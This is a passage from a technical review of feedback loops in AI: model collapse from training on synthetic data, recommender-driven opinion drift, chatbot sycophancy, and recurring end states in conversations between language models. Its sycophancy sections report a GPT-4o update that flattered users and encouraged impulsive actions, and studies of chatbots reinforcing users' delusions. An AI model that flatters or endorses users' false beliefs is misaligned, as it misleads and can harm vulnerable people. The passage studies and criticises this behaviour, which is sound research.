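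Wei and colleagues also ran four image generators on CIFAR-10. More synthetic data lowered image quality in every network, and denser networks generally became uniform faster. These trends are consistent with the theory, but they do not test the threshold, because the amplification factors depend on the equilibrium, which is unknown.

### How little real data is enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study accumulation for general families of distributions, with $n$ new synthetic samples per generation. They assume that the log-likelihood is smooth near the true parameters and that the data carry some information about every parameter. If $n$ is at least a constant times a power of $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of generations, then with high probability the error of model $T$ is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n$. This holds even if real data are by then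 a tiny share of the pool. For a fixed $n$, however, the guarantee covers only a finite number of generations.

They also show that keeping the real data is not enough without such assumptions. In one construction, the real data are uniform between 0 and 1, but models in the family can place a little probability between 2 and 3, and part of it can form a spike. The spike can be extremely narrow only if the model gives it substantial weight.

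1. The first model fits the real data almost perfectly but puts a probability of about $1/(4n)$ between 2 and 3.
2. Among its $n$ synthetic samples, there is therefore a chance of roughly one in five that at least one lands there.
3. A very narrow spike on that sample raises the likelihood so much that the second model adopts it, along with the weight it requires.

The second model is then far from the truth, although its training set still contains every real example. This family has to be chosen to suit $n$. Another construction works for all $n$ at once, but the number of generations before collapse then grows with $n$, possibly as slowly as $\log\log n$. Barzilai and Shamir call the examples artificial and doubt that collapse could happen this fast unless, as in these examples, a slight change of parameters can produce a very different model.

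On the web, new human work keeps arriving along with the synthetic material. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, find the exact boundary for this case when the data are Gaussian. A fraction $r_t$ of each new batch is real, the batch makes up a fraction $w_t$ of the enlarged pool, and the model cannot tell real samples from synthetic ones. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

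$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty r_t w_t = \infty.$$

The criterion is a stability condition on the error of the mean. On average, each generation multiplies this error by $1 - r_t w_t$, and the product of these factors tends to zero exactly when $\sum_t r_t w_t$ is infinite. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$, so any constant positive share of real data is enough. A share that falls like $1/\ln t$ is also enough, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ is not. After a million generations, those shares would be about 7% and 0.1%.

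Convergence can be too slow to be useful, though. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls as fast as it would with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. At 90% synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times as much. The error can also rise at first. With 20 initial real samples and batches of 10 that are 90% synthetic, it rises by 25% before it starts to fall.

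Turgeman and Tirer trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in the same way. With some real images in every batch, quality stayed better than at the start, and with no real images it never improved but remained bounded, as the theory predicts. When the synthetic share was large but below 100%, quality stopped improving after a while, although the Gaussian theory predicts continued improvement. The network must therefore add errors that the theory leaves out.

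### Tests on language models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then on its own continuations of them. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round kept the damage minor. The theory assumes that continuations are drawn at random, but the experiment used *beam search*, which looks for likely sequences, so the synthetic text was biased towards common phrases from the start.

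Kazdan and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, starting from about 12,500 real instruction-following examples. The loss on real test data rose with replacement but stayed under control with accumulation, in line with the Gaussian theory.

Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that text-generation software can cause a much faster collapse. Language models use random numbers to choose each token. In vLLM, a common program for running them, setting one random seed for a whole batch gives every request the same random numbers at each position. The tokens those numbers favour then appear in many unrelated texts, and training on those texts makes them more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, those numbers favour the same tokens again.

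Liu and Han separated the two effects in StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique, and this fraction started at 0.98 or higher.

| Seed within a batch | Seeds in the next generation | Diversity after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Reused | 0.15 |
| Shared | New | 0.96 |
| One per request | Reused | 0.998 |
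| One per request | New | 0.999 |

Only the combination was destructive. Here the sampling error constantly pushes the model in one direction, whereas theories of collapse treat it as fresh noise that partly cancels over time. Some of the damage remained after the push was removed. When the collapsed model generated text with a separate seed for each request, its diversity recovered to 0.82, but one favoured phrase still opened 46% of the samples.

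Across eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, separate seeds prevented the fast loss of diversity. Five of the models then drifted slowly, which fits the theory of gradually accumulating errors. The other three became incoherent within three generations. One eventually produced strings of brackets and punctuation that scored as highly diverse, so the diversity measure alone would not have revealed the failure. Liu and Han do not know whether the failure depends on their training recipe.

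They also found a sign of shared seeds in the data that Kazdan and colleagues released. In one iteration of the 27-billion-parameter experiment, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. The theory assumes independent samples, so the duplicates weaken the experiment as a test of it, but nobody has established how much they affected the results.

### Why the warnings and the reassurances differed

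The early warnings of collapse and the later reassurances mostly concerned different update rules. Shumailov and colleagues' theorems assume that developers discard all earlier data in every generation, and under that rule even a Gaussian collapses. When Kazdan and colleagues kept the earlier data, the same Gaussian did not collapse, and both results are correct.

Researchers also meant different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but another group cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

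A third result, reported in *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the theory, is that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the underlying proof involves no repeated retraining. It assumes a fixed source of bad data, so it describes the harm from a constant bias and does not address whether a feedback loop is stable.

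Real training matches none of these rules exactly. Developers keep old data and collect new human work, which favours stability, but they cannot train on an ever-growing pool. When Kazdan and colleagues let data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size random subset, the error rose higher than under full accumulation and then usually levelled off. Developers also select which outputs to keep. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) models selection by people with differing preferences, and proves convergence in some cases that contraction arguments cannot handle and instability in others.

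Schaeffer and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Collapse or Thrive?*, conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic scenarios, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. A model's average error can hold steady even as rare data disappears, because rare cases contribute little to the average.

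## Feedback between recommenders or chatbots and their users

A video app responds to its user within seconds, whereas retraining a model takes weeks or months. The app picks the next video based on what the user has watched, the video changes what the user wants, and the user's next choice affects what the app picks after that. A chatbot and its user form a similar loop, in which the user's opinions change. The system's weights can stay fixed throughout, because the state that changes is the user's tastes or beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

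### A linear model of the loop

Let $x_t$ be a user's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, $s$ the user's initial opinion and $r_t$ the position of the recommended content. A standard assumption is that the next opinion is a weighted average of all three:

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha s + \beta x_t + \gamma r_t, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1.$$

Suppose that the recommender shows content $k$ times as far from neutral as the user, so that $r_t = kx_t$. Then

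$$x_{t+1} = \alpha s + (\beta+\gamma k)\,x_t, \qquad x^* = \frac{\alpha s}{1-\beta-\gamma k}.$$

The *loop gain* is $g = \gamma k/(1-\beta)$. Shifting the recommendations by one unit and holding them there would eventually move the opinion by $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, and the recommender would respond with a shift of $g$ units. For positive $k$ the equilibrium is stable exactly when $g$ is below 1. The table uses $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a user who starts at 0.1.

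| $k$ | Loop gain | Equilibrium | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | Halves in about 2 steps |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | Halves in about 3 steps |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | Halves in about 7 steps |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.40 | Halves in about 14 steps |
| 3.2 | 1.07 | −1.0 | Grows by 2% per step |

A recommender that mirrors the user exactly ($k = 1$) leaves the opinion where it began. If the recommender overshoots ($1 < k < 3$), the equilibrium moves outwards and the opinion approaches it more slowly. At $k = 3$ there is no equilibrium. Above $k = 3$ an equilibrium exists again but is unstable, so the opinion drifts away from it towards the positive extreme.

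The drift has a limit, because no content lies beyond 1. Once the recommender shows only content at 1, the opinion settles at $(0.02 + 0.1)/0.3 = 0.4$, which is no further than the stable loop takes it at $k = 2.5$. How far a user's opinion can drift therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$, the pull of the initial opinion.

### What the recommender models assume

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) uses this opinion rule with a more realistic recommender. Every article takes one of two positions, 1 or −1, and the user is more likely to click on one that agrees with them. The recommender usually shows whichever position has had the higher click rate so far, and shows the other with a small probability $\epsilon$. The click counts are part of the state, so chance clicks early on can affect later recommendations.

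In most simulations one position came to dominate. The user's average opinion then tends to

$$\frac{\alpha s \pm \gamma(1-2\epsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

With the weights above and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a user who starts at 0.1 ends up near 0.37 or near −0.23, depending largely on the first few clicks. With random recommendations, the same user would end up at 0.07. Both outcomes are possible for initial opinions between −0.45 and 0.45, and users who start outside that range get recommendations that match their side. More randomness weakens the effect but reduces the platform's clicks.

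In that model the initial opinion always pulls the user back. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) omits this pull and lets interest in an item take any value. It calls a user's interests *strongly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point tends to infinity, and *weakly degenerate* if that distance eventually exceeds every bound, even if it later falls back. Weak degeneracy is a very weak property, because interests that nearly always return to normal still satisfy it if they make rare excursions that grow without limit.

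Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Each click changed the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and each missed click changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Four of the recommenders quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fastest had exact information about how each item would affect the user, and random selection was the slowest, so better prediction speeds up the drift in interest in this model. As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

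Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, prove where a user ends up. Preferences $p$ and items $q$ are vectors of length 1, and $p\cdot q$ measures how much the user likes the item. Seeing an item moves $p$ towards it if the user likes it and away from it otherwise:

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t\cdot q)\,q.$$

If the platform keeps showing the same item, $p$ converges to $q$ from any start with $p_0\cdot q > 0$, and to $-q$ from any start with $p_0\cdot q < 0$. These two regions of attraction are half-spheres. With $\eta = 0.1$, a user whose liking for an item starts at 0.1 reaches 0.70 after 24 showings and 0.996 after 50. Maximising ratings is then almost trivial, because the platform can repeatedly show any item the user likes slightly. High ratings may therefore come from steering the user's preferences instead of learning them.

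Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim instead to keep preferences close to where they began. They show how to choose a mix of items that approximately achieves this, provided the catalogue is varied enough. This is controlled invariance, so it does not guarantee that the recommender in use will do the same.

The platform's objective can itself cause instability. In Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, users influence one another as well, and their opinions converge if the recommender is absent. The recommender minimises a running cost. For one user and one topic, leaving out some terms, that cost is $px^2 - exu + wu^2$, where $u$ is the recommendation, $e$ rewards engagement, $p$ penalises extreme opinions and $w$ penalises strong recommendations. It is positive for every non-zero $x$ and $u$ only if

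$$e^2 < 4pw.$$

When both penalties are 1, the engagement weight must be below 2. Above the limit, the usual stability guarantee no longer holds. Mariano and Frasca give examples in which the cost-minimising design leaves an unstable mode or in which no best design exists. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) stays within the limit by design.

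### Whether real users drift

All these results depend on an assumed rule for how the user responds, and the field evidence on that rule is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that both the recommendations and the users' choices narrowed over time. They also cite a study of Facebook which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of very similar items, which is negative feedback and would pull the user back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

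A 2024 audit of YouTube by Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, on average, recommendations led to less partisan viewing than users' own choices, most clearly for heavy viewers of partisan videos. The audit used bots that first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the users, while others followed only the recommendations. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos. This switch is a proper test of whether the recommender, rather than a person, returns after a displacement.

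In an experiment published in 2023, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. In the linear model, breaking the loop returns a user's opinion to the equilibrium for unpersonalised content, so this null result is evidence against a large gain with a fast return to that equilibrium. It is weaker evidence against slow drift over years, or against a strong effect on a small group that the average would hide.

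### Chatbots and feedback through training

A chatbot and its users form two feedback loops. Within a conversation, each message becomes part of the text that produces the next one. The state is that text and the user's beliefs. Over months, developers train new versions on what users wrote or approved of, so the weights also change.

OpenAI had a public failure in the slow loop on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their views whether or not they were right. It also validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

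In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

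The episode is good evidence for one half of the loop, since users' approval helped to change the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody learned whether the other half would follow, with a more flattering model drawing more approval for flattery and that approval making the next version even more flattering.

Qiu and colleagues model the slow loop for a whole population. One language model learns from $N-1$ users and advises all of them, and everyone is trying to estimate the same number. Each user also receives a stream of noisy but accurate measurements. The model gives each user's reported belief a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's answer a weight $\lambda_2$. Both treat what they hear as independent evidence, so users count their own opinions again when the model repeats them. The loop gain is

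$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

Everybody converges to the truth when the value is below 1, but above 1 the population almost surely never does. Confidence then grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only linearly, so new measurements soon carry almost no weight and the early errors become permanent. The belief settles because confidence is unstable. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The theorem assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and independent sources of model knowledge counteract this effect.

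Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the feedback loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on a third-party site. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after each of three changes of model version. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, they found a decline on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The data also do not show that the new versions had learned from these users. They call the evidence early-stage.

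If double counting is the problem, a model could learn to discount reports that derive from its own earlier output. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to do this and tested them over three rounds in which simulated people repeated each model's conclusions back to it without adding evidence. Drift fell by 65–77% for Qwen models and by 79–91% for Phi models. A formula set how much the simulated people trusted the model, so the test measures only the model's half of the loop.

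### Feedback within a conversation

By early 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of people becoming highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this happens only to users who reason badly.

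The simulated user starts with even odds on two hypotheses, one of which is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each hypothesis with the probability they currently give it. With probability $1-\pi$, the chatbot replies with a real piece of evidence chosen at random, which favours the truth 60% of the time. Otherwise, with probability $\pi$, it is sycophantic and makes whatever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated. The user updates by Bayes' rule, wrongly believing that the chatbot is impartial.

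These assumptions create two basins. If $p$ is the user's current belief in the truth, the next reply supports the truth with probability

$$0.6\,(1-\pi) + \pi p.$$

At $\pi = 0.5$ this is below one half whenever $p$ is below 0.4. Beliefs above 0.4 therefore tend to rise towards the truth, and beliefs below it tend to fall towards the falsehood. One misleading reply lowers the user's belief from 0.5 to exactly 0.4, and a second lowers it to 0.31. If $\pi$ is less than one sixth, the replies favour the truth at every level of belief, and only an unlucky run of replies can mislead the user.

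Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy $\pi$ and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, and half did when $\pi$ was 1. The researchers then removed the feedback by making the false claims random instead of flattering. Fewer users reached 99% certainty at every $\pi$ above zero, so the feedback adds to the harm done by the false claims.

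Two remedies helped only partly. A chatbot limited to true facts can still choose the flattering ones. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how much, were much safer, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. For these wary users, selected facts were more dangerous than invented ones, probably because they are harder to detect. These results assume a user with no other source of information, whereas real people can ask a friend or look something up.

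Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, get the same two-basin picture from a differential equation. Let $H$ be the log-odds that the user gives to a delusion. In the symmetric case,

$$\dot H = aH - 2r\sinh H,$$

where $r$ sets how strongly the user returns to uncertainty, and the gain $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. As in the neuron with a feedback connection to itself, a single stable equilibrium, here at even odds, gives way to two stable beliefs once $a$ exceeds $2r$. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$, the user ends up giving the delusion a probability of 84% or 16%. Strong outside evidence can move the user from one basin to the other. In a related model by Gallacher, which *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises, the chatbot's sycophancy itself adapts to the user's satisfaction, and this speeds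 up the spiral. Ghosh and colleagues chose their values for $a$ and $r$, and did not estimate them from any person or chatbot.

Experiments have measured parts of the loop. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 short conversations, without human participants, in which GPT-4o-mini played both a paranoid user and the chatbot. Paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. The loop gain would also depend on how much of each speaker's paranoia carries over from their own earlier messages, so neither coefficient measures it on its own.

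In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models became steadily more likely to adopt the user's side of a debate over ten turns of objections. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested how models influence users, with people trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Among the 105 who used a standard GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, but individual changes varied widely (standard deviation 22.7).

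### Estimates from real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a gain. They obtained about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds of further ones, and the effect then decays. The table gives the effects in log-odds, where an increase of 1.09 triples the odds.

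| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average during conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining a delusion. If this finding is correct, making a chatbot less agreeable would not remove the largest influence, and developers would also need to test whether it can recover after endorsing a delusion.

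A version of the model without influence from chatbot to user fitted the data significantly worse. This shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but they may not cause them. A manic episode that worsened over an evening could raise the rate of delusional messages on both sides and look like mutual influence. The four strengths are also not enough to determine whether the loop sustains itself or would die out if the user stopped contributing.

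The sample is another difficulty. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recruited many of the participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in the remaining logs showed signs of sycophancy, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether that share is unusual. Conversations also ran longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Such messages might prolong a conversation, or people already attached to the chatbot might both write them and stay longer.

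Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. The studies above track a user's confidence in a rule, the paranoia of a simulated speaker, endorsements of delusions and the variety of concepts in messages, and no conversion exists between these scales. The meaning of "sycophancy" is also unsettled. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for agreeing with false claims, siding with users in personal conflicts, supporting their politics and failing to question how they frame a problem. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a gain by multiplying the effect of a chatbot on its user from one study by the effect of users on a chatbot from another.

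An experiment could measure both in the same people. That paper's chatbots share a tone and a format and differ only in how they respond to the user's views, so randomly assigning people to one of them would remove self-selection. To test for attraction, the researchers would then switch everyone to the neutral chatbot and see whether their beliefs returned to where they had been. Mehta and colleagues rightly consider it unethical to provoke delusions to test this, but the same design would work with mild opinions on harmless subjects. It would not show whether the gain is higher in the vulnerable people who matter most.

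## Recurring end states in conversations between language models

When a chatbot talks with a person, researchers can record the text but not the person's beliefs. If a second language model replaces the person, only the text changes, and researchers can store it, edit it and restart the conversation from any point. This lets them disturb a settled conversation and see whether it returns to the same state. Most of the evidence so far, however, comes from undisturbed conversations.

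### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's behaviour and safety. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them only open-ended instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence.

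Anthropic called this end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without intentional training. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" always appeared, about 96 times per conversation on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In the system card, the 90% figure describes only the turn to consciousness as a topic, though some later accounts apply it to the whole progression.

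The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. When a small change in the rule let the two instances end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual phase.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic compared several generations of Claude, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model.

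| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about failing to finish | 55% |

Bliss did not occur from the 4.5 generation onwards. New training changes the update rule and so can change the end state, which means that a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

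In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) nevertheless found the spiritual state in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models and used a language model to sort each conversation into one of six ordered phases. They counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

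The disagreement about Sonnet 4.5 may come from differences in the prompts and in the definitions of bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues prompted the models to explore any direction "that calls to you" and to engage "authentically". Their judge also counted quiet meditative prose as bliss, whereas Anthropic described bliss as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

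Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted how fast the phase was changing against the phase. For the four models that reached bliss, the rate approached zero in the last two phases, which they interpreted as convergence on a stable node, an equilibrium that trajectories approach without oscillating. However, the scale stops at six, so a conversation at the top cannot rise further. Staying at the top shows persistence, but nobody perturbed these conversations to test whether they would return to it.

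The scale also misses other ways of getting stuck. Late in one Grok conversation, successive messages opened with "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch" and moved on to the next step in the same court case. The judge placed this conversation in the first phase, "initialization".

An end state can affect what a model does next. Models generally gave safe answers to harmful requests more often when their context included a finished conversation, and the increase was larger when that conversation had reached bliss. But the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and harmful requests to DeepSeek also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic.

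### Where debates end

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for typical end points in more ordinary conversations. Pairs of models held 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one side told to support a position and the other to oppose it. The two sides were either the same model (*self-play*) or different models (*mixed play*). Seven models took part in both, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for 10 turns.

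Ko and Geiping turned each message into a vector of 384 numbers with a sentence-embedding network, which gives similar texts similar vectors. They then subtracted the average vector for each topic so that the remaining differences would reflect the model and its style more than the topic. Self-play debates by different models started in the same area of this space and drifted apart, and each model's final messages occupied a separate area.

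They call these areas "attractor-like basins" and say they mean this as an analogy. They use "basin" for a set of end points, whereas in stability theory it means a set of starting points.

To measure how distinct the areas are, they defined a basin separation score. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s end points from their centre $\mu_A$, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between an end point of $A$ and one of $B$. The score is

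$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B\ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take values above 1 to mean that a model's end points are separate from those of its nearest neighbour. But the score can never be below 1. Expanding the squares gives

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W(A)},$$

where $B$ is the nearest model. Two models with identical clouds of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. For Nemotron, the squared distance between its centre and that of Gemini Flash is only about 31% of its own spread. The clouds could still be distinct along some direction in 384 dimensions, but the score does not establish it.

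A silhouette score is more informative. It compares each end point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the end points by model gave a score of 0.066 in a two-dimensional projection. Random relabelling almost never produced a score that high, so the model does affect where conversations end, but the groups overlap heavily.

The pattern remained when Ko and Geiping gave both sides a neutral role instead of opposing ones, repeated selected debates with new random seeds, or used a different embedding. These checks are good evidence that each model has a characteristic way of ending a debate.

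Distinctive clouds are weaker evidence of attraction, because a model with a distinctive style would produce one without any pull towards it. Attraction should bring different conversations by the same model closer together, at least if they start far apart compared with the size of the attractor. Ko and Geiping measured how widely each model's messages varied across topics at the first turn and at the last. The spread shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, and grew for the other five. A broad attractor could still allow this growth, but the measurements do not show that one exists.

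### Pull between different models

When two different models talked to each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself on the same topic. The distance fell by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

One model often moved more than the other. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model's end point in mixed play had moved along the line from its own self-play end point (0) to its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, by 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, by 0.67, though it debated only one partner. Four of Haiku's five partners clearly moved toward it more than it moved toward them. With the fifth, Qwen, the two movements were nearly equal.

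Some of this apparent pull could be chance. If a model's self-play debate happened to end in an unusual place, almost any other debate by that model would end nearer the model's typical position, and so probably nearer its partner's. The measure would count this as pull even if the partner had no influence.

The content of the messages supports a real effect, though. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku than when debating themselves. Each mixed pair or larger group of agents is a separate system with its own update rule, so its end points may differ from those of its members in self-play.

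### A cycle in repeated paraphrasing

Repeated paraphrasing is a simpler loop and a clearer example of an attractor. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round's text closely resembled the text from two rounds earlier, so the models ended up alternating between two wordings. This is a cycle of period two, like the retraining loop in the simplified school that alternates between two predictions.

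The idea of a cycle applies here because the model receives only the latest version, so that text is the whole state and does not keep growing. Since the paraphrases tend to preserve meaning, two sentences with different meanings cannot both end in the same pair of wordings, so there must be many such cycles.

### Growing text and random choices

The text of a conversation grows with every turn, so the same state never occurs twice and there is no equilibrium in the strict sense. Researchers therefore look for attractors in a summary of the text, such as an embedding of the last message or a phase label. A summary leaves out part of the state, so two conversations with the same last message can continue differently if their earlier messages differ.

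The choice of summary can reverse a result. In Ko and Geiping's full 384-dimensional space, the spread of Gemini Flash's messages fell to 60% of its initial value, but in the two-dimensional projection they use for their plots, the same spread grew almost sixfold. The two dimensions that Lopez-Sola and colleagues plot contain only about 16% of the variation between messages.

Random sampling is a further difficulty, because even a conversation that has settled may leave its usual topics after an unlikely choice of words. A random process that lingers in some regions may describe this better than a deterministic attractor. Suppose that a conversation outside the spiritual phase enters it with probability $a$ per turn, and that one inside leaves with probability $b$. A conversation that starts outside is then inside after $t$ turns with probability

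$$\frac{a}{a+b}\Big(1-(1-a-b)^t\Big).$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.001$, chosen only for illustration, this is 95% after 30 turns, and a visit lasts 1,000 turns on average. An experimenter who watched for 30 turns would see nearly every conversation arrive and hardly any leave. The end state would look like a deterministic attractor, although every conversation would eventually leave it.

Researchers can estimate $b$ by letting settled conversations run much longer, and $a$ by starting conversations in many different ways. If $a$ depends strongly on how a conversation starts, the description needs more than two regions.

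### Displacing a settled conversation

To test attraction directly, an experimenter could let a conversation settle, insert messages on another topic, and then let it continue. The experimenter would measure how often the conversation returned to its settled state, how many turns that took, and how both results changed with the length of the insertion. Undisturbed copies of the same conversation would show how much of the movement was random.

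*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) comes closest to this test. In the main experiment, a single model, GPT-4o mini, continued its own text for 30 steps. At a fixed step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens from a late stage of another run. Kaplanski then clustered the embeddings of recent text and checked whether each run ended in the same cluster as an undisturbed twin.

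Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins. With longer insertions, the share levelled off at about 67%. But twins with no insertion also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the insertions added at most about 32 percentage points. Inserting off-topic text had little effect.

A run can also end in a different cluster without having left its original one at the insertion. Kaplanski therefore made a separate count of the runs that left their cluster at the insertion and were still outside it at the end.

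| Text that the program kept | Tokens inserted | Runs displaced and still outside at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% |
| Everything | 400 | About 50% |
| Everything | 1,500 | 75–80% |

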